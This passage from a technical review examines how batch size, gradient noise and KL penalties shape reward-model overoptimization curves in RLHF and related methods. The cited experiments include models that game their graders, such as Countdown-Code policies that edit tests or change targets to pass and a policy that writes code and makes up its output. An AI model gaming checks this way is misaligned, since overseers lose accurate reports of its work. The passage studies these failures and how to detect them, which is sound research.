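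### Steps, KL and the KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the PPO step count, so $d$ grew about linearly with steps. Under the formula, a gold reward that peaks at step 1,000 would fall back to its starting level at about step 2,700.

In the earlier model of drift, KL from noise grows only linearly with the number of updates, so noise probably caused only a small part of the drift in these runs.

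Gao and colleagues next varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted like early stopping: a stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without it. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two rewards, so they set it to zero in all their other RL experiments. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

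The equivalence between early stopping and a KL penalty might fail, for example, when a small batch is combined with a badly tuned learning rate. Early stopping can't undo movement that noise has already caused, but a penalty opposes movement in every direction, including directions that bring no reward. At equal KL, the penalized policy would then have moved further along the true gradient, so its gold reward would be higher before the peak and lower after it. Gao and colleagues saw no such difference, which also suggests that their runs had little noise.

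Gao and colleagues also observed that PPO's clip, which restrains the policy indirectly, seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why. The clip removes less of the gradient when batches are small, so batch size could affect overoptimization through the clip even if noise itself has no effect.

### The batch size behind the curves

The appendix to the conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives one set of hyperparameters for all the experiments: an RL batch size of 256, 128 minibatches per epoch and a clip range of 0.2. Gao and colleagues never varied the batch size. They mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings might produce different trends.

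The best-known overoptimization curves come from a single batch size, but it isn't clear how many rollouts went into each update. If 256 is the size of a minibatch in rollouts, then $B = 256$ and each epoch covered 32,768 rollouts. If 256 is the size of the whole round, the 128 minibatches had only two rollouts each. The quadratic growth of KL fits the first reading more easily, but it doesn't rule out the second, because noise can also average out over many small updates.

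### What noise would do to the curve

To see how noise could distort such a curve, suppose that the gold reward depends only on movement along the true gradient and that noise adds KL without changing either reward. Let $s$ be the distance moved along the true gradient and $\rho$ the ratio of noise KL to signal KL. Then

$$d = s\sqrt{1+\rho}, \qquad R = s(\alpha - \beta\log s)$$

The peak is still at $s = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and has the same height, but the KL there is $1 + \rho$ times as large. This follows from the fitted law, but no experiment has tested it.

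The table continues the example with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. It compares a run without noise to one with $\rho = 2.5$, the ratio from the earlier example of plain gradient descent on 16 rollouts with an unadjusted step size. The proxy reward is assumed to rise by 0.6 per unit of $s$ because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow about linearly with $d$.

| Total KL | Gold, no noise | Gold, noisy | Proxy, no noise | Proxy, noisy |
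|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 2.68 | 1.43 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 4.45 | 2.38 |
| 150 | 1.21 | 1.47 | 7.35 | 3.93 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 1.35 | 12.00 | 6.41 |

At a KL of 150 nats, the noisy run has the higher gold reward because it has optimized less, as its lower proxy reward shows. If it trains until its proxy reward is also 7.35, its gold reward will fall to the same 1.21, at a KL of 525. Comparing the runs at equal KL therefore makes the noisy run look safer than it is at 150 nats, and worse than it is below about 96 nats.

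With a constant $\rho$, the noisy curve has exactly the same form as the original, so fitting the formula wouldn't reveal the problem. The fit would only give smaller coefficients, with $\beta$ falling from 0.2 to 0.107 and $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.388. A researcher who compared the two values of $\beta$ might conclude that small batches make the policy less prone to overoptimization. In a real run, $\rho$ would fall as rollouts accumulate, so the early part of the curve would be stretched most. The peak would still move by the factor $1 + \rho$, with $\rho$ measured at the peak.

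The distortion is usually smaller than in the table. In the earlier Adam example with an unchanged learning rate, the small-batch run had 26% more KL for the same movement along the gradient, so its peak would come at a 26% higher KL. Retuning the learning rate by the square-root rule removes the distortion.

### Comparing runs at equal proxy reward

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. RL needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, and more KL to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although RL started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

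The same reasoning applies to batch sizes. Two runs with the same proxy reward have done equally well on the training objective, so a difference in gold reward means that one of them reached that proxy reward in a worse way. In the table's model the difference is zero by construction. If noise does real damage, for example by pushing the policy to unfamiliar answers that the proxy overrates, the noisy run will have less gold reward at the same proxy reward. A comparison at equal KL mixes that damage with the effect of the noisy run having optimized the proxy less.

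*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence that inaccurate updates yield less gold reward for the same KL. In its experiment, the reward model is periodically retrained while a 1-billion-parameter policy learns to summarize. Training longer between retrainings gave a higher gold score at the same KL. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the critic is inaccurate just after each change of reward model and misdirects the first updates. However, changing the retraining schedule also changes the reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gradient quality.

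Comparing runs at equal proxy reward also has weaknesses, such as failing when the proxy reaches its ceiling. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter policies to answer science questions, with a language model judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. Late in training, their standard run and a modified one had average training rewards of 94.8% and 95.7%, but a stronger judge gave them 50.4% and 57.4% on new questions. Matching such runs by training reward is therefore a poor way to tell how far each has exploited the judge.

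A second difficulty is measurement error. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.25, so a small-batch run will often appear to reach a target score before it has. Experimenters need to score checkpoints from both runs on the same large set of held-out prompts. They still need to record the KL as well, since a policy can lose abilities that neither the proxy nor the gold reward measures.

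The apparent effect of a KL penalty can depend on whether policies are compared at equal KL or at equal proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty made no difference to the gold reward at equal KL. But a penalized policy reaches a given proxy reward at a lower KL, so at equal proxy reward it would have less gold reward than an unpenalized policy before the gold reward peaks and more after the peak.

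### Do later studies confirm the laws?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the RL formula to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model and instead trains the policy on pairs of answers so that, relative to the starting policy, the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with three such methods and seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

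The win rate typically rose and then fell as KL increased, and several of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their highest win rate after training on a quarter of the data. The RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but aren't enough to distinguish the two formulas.

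Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model deteriorated much sooner than their larger ones. This may be because the policy in DPO is also its own implicit reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker proxy.

The most recent reanalysis asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

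$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is now the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the preference data and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the bound agrees with the early rise of Gao and colleagues' curves, which is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. Beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats, more KL can't bring more gold reward, because the data contain too little information to tell which answers are better. The useful KL budget therefore grows slowly, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

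Noise can't raise the reward gain above this bound, but it can use up the KL budget. With the ratio of 2.5 from the example, a limit of 12 nats would leave only 3.4 for movement along the gradient. Best-of-$n$ wastes very little KL. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed rewards, choosing the best of 1,000 answers gains 3.24 standard deviations, close to the bound of 3.44 at that KL. Given how KL grew in Gao and colleagues' runs, sampling noise can't explain all of RL's much larger use of KL. Some of it probably comes from consistent side effects of training, such as changes in style that weren't rewarded.

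Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of preference comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a fit with $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. The first two values are too close to settle the exact form for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ for the larger proxies. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the preference labels.

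Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty by selecting or reweighting answers drawn from a fixed model. They did not train a policy, so their experiments have no policy gradient and no gradient noise. The batch of 600 comparisons they report is from reward model training. Their results strengthen the case for a square-root rise and for a limit set by the data, but leave the $d\log d$ term in the RL formula untested.

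### When the curve has another shape

Training on an imperfect proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as possible outcomes. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, for example, every score is wrong but the ranking of answers is correct, so selecting answers by their proxy scores does no harm.

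*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy seems to decline from the start. A legal reasoning model trained with GRPO had 50% accuracy on 84 test questions after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The logged KL never exceeded 0.01, so a developer who relied on low KL as a sign of safety would have missed the decline. GRPO trainers commonly log KL per token, and if this one did, a 300-token answer at step 45 would have a total KL of about 2 nats, which is still small. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 points of accuracy on a larger test, and its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

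The KL at which overoptimization starts can also differ between models of different sizes trained in the same way. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual KL penalty with a reward for keeping answers varied. At similar levels of KL, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. The method was also very sensitive to the learning rate. In one setting, raising it tenfold, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, was enough to cause overoptimization. Under the square-root rule, a developer who makes the batch 100 times smaller without changing the learning rate ends up with a rate 10 times too high.

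### Recent runs with language models as judges

The gold reward also rises and then falls when a language model judge replaces the numerical reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of answers from the current policy. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold reward and converted each judge's preferences into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

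In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating under the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Based on these fitted ratings, the training judge would prefer the later policy's stories about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's about 85% of the time. Ratings at single checkpoints are unreliable, though. The gold rating at step 450 was 577, 76 points higher than at step 460.

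Weaker regularization gave better results in these experiments, with the peak gold rating rising from 357 to 1,122 as the DPO coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002. This is expected if the penalty acts like early stopping and all the runs were still on the rising side of the curve. Raychev and colleagues did not fit a law in KL because their saved KL values had been smoothed and some were negative.

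Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same divergence with GRPO. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each step. It removes the same part for every answer to a given prompt. This deliberately adds noise to the reward, so it is relevant to whether noise can protect against hacking.

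The added noise is selective. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability $f$, an answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation has mean and variance

$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer is above its group's average on it. Suppose that half the criteria are dropped and two answers each have a total advantage of 1. If one answer owes it all to a single criterion, the standard deviation of its advantage is 0.5, as large as the mean. If the other gains 0.1 on each of ten criteria, its standard deviation is only 0.16. A small batch has no such preference, since it makes the estimate noisier for broad improvements and narrow tricks alike.

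Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score late in training by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. The gain in medicine is hard to distinguish from chance, because two runs with the same settings on a 4-billion-parameter model differed by 3.1 points. Yang, Guo and colleagues also compared runs at equal levels of *overclaim*, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. At 40% overclaim in medicine, the gold score was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without it. This comparison still works when the training reward is near its ceiling, so it would be useful for runs with different batch sizes.

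The main studies used these sample sizes:

| Study | Optimization | Gold measure | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO | 6-billion-parameter reward model | RL batch of 256 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO and two relatives | GPT-4 | 128 stored pairs per update |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | 32-billion-parameter judge | 64 new pairs per update, before filtering |
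| Yang, Guo and colleagues | GRPO | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 rollouts per prompt |
| Aouad and colleagues | Selection and reweighting | 70-billion-parameter reward model | No policy updates |

None of these experiments varied the number of prompts or rollouts used for each policy update. Their curves show how the gold reward changes as optimization continues at one batch size, so any prediction for another batch size has to come from theory.

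## Evidence from runs that vary sampling and watch for reward hacking

A few experiments vary how the trainer samples rollouts and also look for signs of reward hacking. Most of them keep the batch size $B$ fixed and change how many answers the trainer throws away, how old the rollouts are, or how the rollouts are divided among prompts.

### Sampling more answers than the trainer keeps

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two graders to train models on mathematics problems. A rule checked the final answer, and a *process reward model* scored each step of the reasoning. Their method, PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on. It samples $n$ rollouts per prompt and keeps $m$, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as possible. Among the right answers, it prefers those with the highest average step scores. One version picks the wrong answers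 at random, and another prefers those with the lowest step scores.

With $m$ fixed at 4, Ye and colleagues raised $n$ from 4 to 8, 12 and 16 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose at first and then fell. When they used the step scores to select only the correct answers, accuracy fell later, after $n = 12$. They attribute the decline to hacking of the process reward, but they didn't measure hacking in this comparison.

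The trainer always learned from 4 rollouts per prompt, so the sweep tests selection pressure rather than gradient noise. If half the answers are right and their step scores follow a normal distribution, the trainer keeps the two highest-scoring right answers out of 2, 4, 6 or 8, and their average score is 0, 0.66, 0.95 or 1.14 standard deviations above the mean. Raising $n$ therefore makes the trainer select harder on an imperfect score, as in best-of-$n$ sampling. A larger $n$ also makes a group more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, which could explain part of the early rise. This probably isn't the main reason, because filtering at random did only slightly better than plain GRPO.

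Adding the step scores to the reward made the hacking much clearer. Answers grew uncontrollably long and lost nearly all their variety. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for plain GRPO and 51.7% for PROF. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.7%, compared with 23.6% for plain GRPO. Changing the reward caused this without a smaller batch.

### Older rollouts and longer answers

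An earlier study, *ODIN* (2024), examined a common form of reward hacking in RLHF, in which a model learns to write longer answers because the reward model favours length. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with many PPO settings and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting policy's answers with the starting model's. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, they compared policies whose answers had similar lengths.

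The runs varied the number of rollouts per round of sampling, using 32, 64 or 256. Each update used 32 rollouts, so a round contained one, two or eight updates. The researchers expected older rollouts to reduce hacking, because an older policy hacks less. Instead, larger rounds made long answers more likely, and ratings at around the starting model's answer length were best with 32 rollouts per round.

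Every run made 702 updates on 32 rollouts each, so this comparison measures the effect of outdated data rather than batch size. It is mildly reassuring for a developer whose small batches are always fresh, but it can't show whether 512 fresh rollouts per update would have been better.

A tighter PPO clip raised the best ratings at a given length by about 2.5 points. When rewards were also capped, the pattern became irregular, and clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2. The clip does nothing in the run with one update per round, so that run's good result must have another cause.

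### Group size and competing rewards

*MO-GRPO* (2025) comes closest to testing how group size affects reward hacking. It used more than one reward to train models to translate from English to Japanese. As group size increased from 2 to 4 to 6 with plain GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 to 0.87, while BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, fell from 0.67 to 0.65 to 0.64.

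The apparent increase in hacking with larger groups may come from further optimization, because if the runs went through the same prompts, the groups of 6 used three times as many rollouts as the groups of 2. Readability and BLEURT are also both objectives of the task, so the result shows one reward improving at the expense of another, not a fall in a separate gold reward. With the rewards on comparable scales, BLEURT stayed at 0.68–0.69 and readability at 0.75–0.76 for every group size, so the scale of the rewards seems to have mattered more than the group size.

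*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) seems to show the opposite. A DAPO run with groups of 2 had poor accuracy, moved far from the earlier policy and wrote noticeably shorter answers, while larger groups were more accurate. But the run with groups of 2 had no KL penalty, and GRPO's answers also became shorter when the penalty was weak, with some skipping the reasoning and still earning the reward. The missing penalty could therefore explain the drift and the short answers.

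Ono and colleagues' comparison is better controlled than either of these because they kept $B$ constant and used a gold reward model. They found no clear trend across groups of 4, 8 and 16. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) used the same design for robot policies, dividing 512 rollouts per update into groups of 8, 16 or 32, but it did not study hacking. A similar experiment with a hackable reward, plus a second series that varied $B$ at a fixed group size, would separate the effect of group size from that of $B$.

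### Testbeds with a fixed batch size

Some researchers build tasks with a known loophole so they can count hacks exactly. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), the policy has to combine several numbers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. A hack is an answer that passes the returned test but fails the original problem.

Khalifa and colleagues ran all their GRPO experiments on two GPUs with a batch size of 32 and 8 rollouts per prompt, using LoRA for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Their training library, verl, usually counts batch size in prompts, which would give 256 rollouts per update. Six of eight models did not learn to hack from RL alone. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks. After RL with the same settings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96%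 of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning, Qwen's rate also stayed near zero.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similarly wide range of outcomes by changing the grader. They trained policies to add and subtract decimals, using 256 rollouts per update, 4 for each of 64 problems. The altered grader accepted every correct answer and any answer containing a chosen word. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate grader, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

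The outcomes differed because the policy learned different behavior along with each word. "Certainly" became a polite opening to mostly sound reasoning, but "python" led the policy to write code and make up the code's output. The plateau and the collapse both recurred across three random seeds, so random variation in sampling did not determine which one occurred at this batch size.

Neither testbed study reports a comparison of batch or group sizes. Both show how much hacking can vary at a fixed batch size, so it is risky to compare a small-batch run with someone else's large-batch run on another model or grader.

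Egashira and colleagues also made the loophole unreliable. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the loophole. Unreliable acceptance lowers a hack's average reward, whereas a small batch makes the estimate of that average less accurate without changing the average itself, so these results don't show that small-batch noise protects against hacking.

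One of their null results fits the earlier argument about discovery. An instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve resembled the curve from training with an accurate grader. If the run lasted the usual 500 updates, the model produced 128,000 rollouts without using the loophole.

### Two small runs as case reports

The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the difference between an answer's length and 20 characters. The author used TRL's example script on four GPUs, with 8 answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. With TRL's other defaults, each update would use 32 rollouts from four prompts.

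Before the run had used 1% of the dataset, the policy was filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every answer was then 256 characters long, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty still affected training. The penalty pulled the logged KL back to about 0.05, so the last KL value alone would not have shown how far the policy had moved.

It's debatable whether this was reward hacking. An answer of 256 characters scores −236, far below the maximum of 0. The policy may still have gained reward during training, because 256 tokens of ordinary English would be about 1,000 characters long and score much worse. The author suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a shorter token limit, a stronger KL penalty or a judge that penalizes nonsense. A lower learning rate or a larger batch might also have helped, but one run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

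In the second case, a run from Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack without having seen any examples of hacking. In one problem it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After a few failed attempts, it changed the target to 175, the value of 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. By the end of training, about 60% of its answers were hacks, all of which changed the target.

Six of the eight models trained with the same batch size and learning rate did not hack, so those settings were not enough to cause the hacking, though a developer who saw only this run might also blame them. Hacking required both the loophole and something about the model.

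To test whether batch size was responsible, a developer would have to repeat the run with a larger $B$ and a retuned learning rate. Gradient accumulation makes the larger batch possible on the same GPU. To test whether the reward was responsible, the developer would have to repeat the run at the original $B$ with a corrected reward. Both comparisons need several seeds. In one setting with a universal leak, Li, Pandey and Chen found that hacking ended below its starting level in five of ten seeds and above it in the other five.

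### Seeing a hack in a small batch

Small batches also make hacks harder to notice. If a hack occurs with frequency $p$, a developer who inspects $n$ independent rollouts has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of seeing at least one instance, the same formula as for discovery.

The last column of the table gives the highest plausible frequency of the hack, at 95% confidence, when none of the inspected rollouts contains it.

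| Rollouts inspected | Chance of seeing a 1% hack | Chance of seeing a 0.1% hack | Highest plausible frequency if none is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.8% | 31% |
| 32 | 28% | 3% | 9% |
| 256 | 92% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 2,048 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 0.15% |

Finding no reward hacking in a batch of 8 rollouts is therefore weak evidence that the policy isn't hacking, and it is even weaker if all 8 rollouts answer the same prompt. If a hack appears in every answer to 1% of the prompts and nowhere else, a batch of 8 rollouts from one prompt has a 1% chance of containing it, while 256 rollouts from 32 prompts have a 28% chance.

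The developer can combine batches, since 32 updates with 8 rollouts each also give 256 rollouts to inspect. If the learning rate has been lowered to match the smaller batch, the developer finds the hack after more updates but about the same number of rollouts. If it hasn't, the policy changes more while the developer collects those rollouts, and a rare hack may become common before anyone sees it.

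Inspection has to mean checking whether the answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone isn't enough. If the grader gives the same scores in a case where every accepted answer is right and a case where some are wrong, the rewards, gradients and policies have the same distribution in both, so an alarm based on them would go off equally often. Logging more rollouts wouldn't help. In their experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the grader checked only the last two. After GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

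If a developer can check only a random fraction $a$ of the accepted answers, the chance of finding a hack becomes $1 - (1 - ap)^n$. For a hack that occurs in 1% of rollouts, checking a quarter of the accepted answers lowers the chance of catching it among 256 rollouts from 92% to 47%. Some hacks can be caught without this sampling. In Countdown-Code, a simple file comparison catches every attempt to change the test or the target.

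A larger sample before training can make up for small batches during training. Egashira and colleagues drew 9,216 answers from the starting model and counted the three-word phrases in them. They then used an accurate grader to calculate each phrase's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain it. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse when the faulty grader rewarded them. A single GPU can collect such a sample a few answers at a time, but the method needs correctness labels.

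### Noisy curves of reward and KL

The rewards logged during training also fluctuate more when the batch is small. With a pass rate of 50%, the average reward has a standard error of 0.18 for 8 independent rollouts and 0.03 for 256. A fall in the pass rate from 50% to 40% would be hard to see with 8 rollouts. Choosing a checkpoint by the reward on its training batch is also misleading. If the true pass rate stays at 50% for 100 updates with 8 rollouts each, the best batch will typically have a pass rate of about 90%.

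KL estimates are also noisy when batches are small. A common estimate averages the logarithm of the ratio between the current and starting policies' probabilities for each answer. If these log ratios follow a normal distribution with mean $D$, where $D$ is the true KL, their variance must be $2D$ for the probabilities to add up to 1. Under this assumption, the standard error at a KL of 2 nats is 0.71 for 8 rollouts and 0.13 for 256. Although the true KL can't be negative, an estimate from 8 rollouts will be negative about 39% of the time when the true KL is 0.02.

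Averaging over steps reduces this noise. An average over 32 updates with 8 rollouts each is about as precise as one batch of 256, but it lags behind the current policy by about 16 updates. Experimenters should average over equal numbers of rollouts when comparing runs with different batch sizes. A 10-update window covers 5,120 rollouts at $B = 512$ and only 80 at $B = 8$, so the small-batch curve would look noisier even if the policies behaved identically.

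Smoothing can also obscure when hacking begins. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their curves with a rolling average, and some of their models went from almost no hacking to frequent hacking within 100 steps. Scoring saved checkpoints on one large set of prompts avoids the lag from smoothing but requires more generation.

### Four ways to match runs

Even with precise measurements, the apparent effect of batch size depends on which checkpoints the experimenter compares. Suppose two runs use Adam with the same learning rate, one with $B = 256$ and the other with $B = 64$, and noise dominates both gradients. Each small-batch update then moves the policy half as far along the true gradient.

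Suppose also that the gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' formula with the earlier values, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so that it peaks at a distance of 7.4. As before, noise adds KL without changing either reward, and $K$ is 4,000. The large-batch run reaches a distance of 4 after 100 updates and 12 after 300. The table gives the gold reward of the small-batch checkpoint that each rule would select.

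| Matching rule | Large-batch run before the peak (gold 1.29) | Large-batch run after the peak (gold 1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Equal rollouts | 1.47 | −0.85 |
| Equal KL | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Equal proxy reward | 1.29 | 1.24 |

At equal updates, the small-batch run has moved half as far as the large-batch run, so it looks worse before the peak and safer after it. At equal rollouts, it has moved twice as far, so it looks better before the peak and less safe after it. At equal KL, it is slightly behind because noise accounts for more of its KL, so it looks slightly worse before the peak and slightly safer after it.

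The gold rewards are equal at equal proxy reward because the example assumes that noise does no other harm. A noisy proxy estimate can still produce a false difference. If a lucky batch makes the small-batch run seem to reach the target at a distance of 3 instead of 4, its gold reward is 1.14 and it looks worse. If a lucky batch makes it seem to reach the target at 10 instead of 12, its gold reward is 1.39 and it looks safer.

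The choice of rule also matters in published comparisons of group size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found different best sizes for fixed data and fixed computation. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which used classical control tasks instead of language models, found that groups of 8 generally beat larger groups for the same number of environment steps, and mostly still did for the same number of training iterations. Neither paper's comparison measured reward hacking.

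Halving the small-batch run's learning rate, as the square-root rule prescribes, removes most of the disagreement in the example. The two runs then move equally far per rollout with equal noise, so matching by rollouts, KL or proxy reward selects the same checkpoints, while matching by updates selects different ones.
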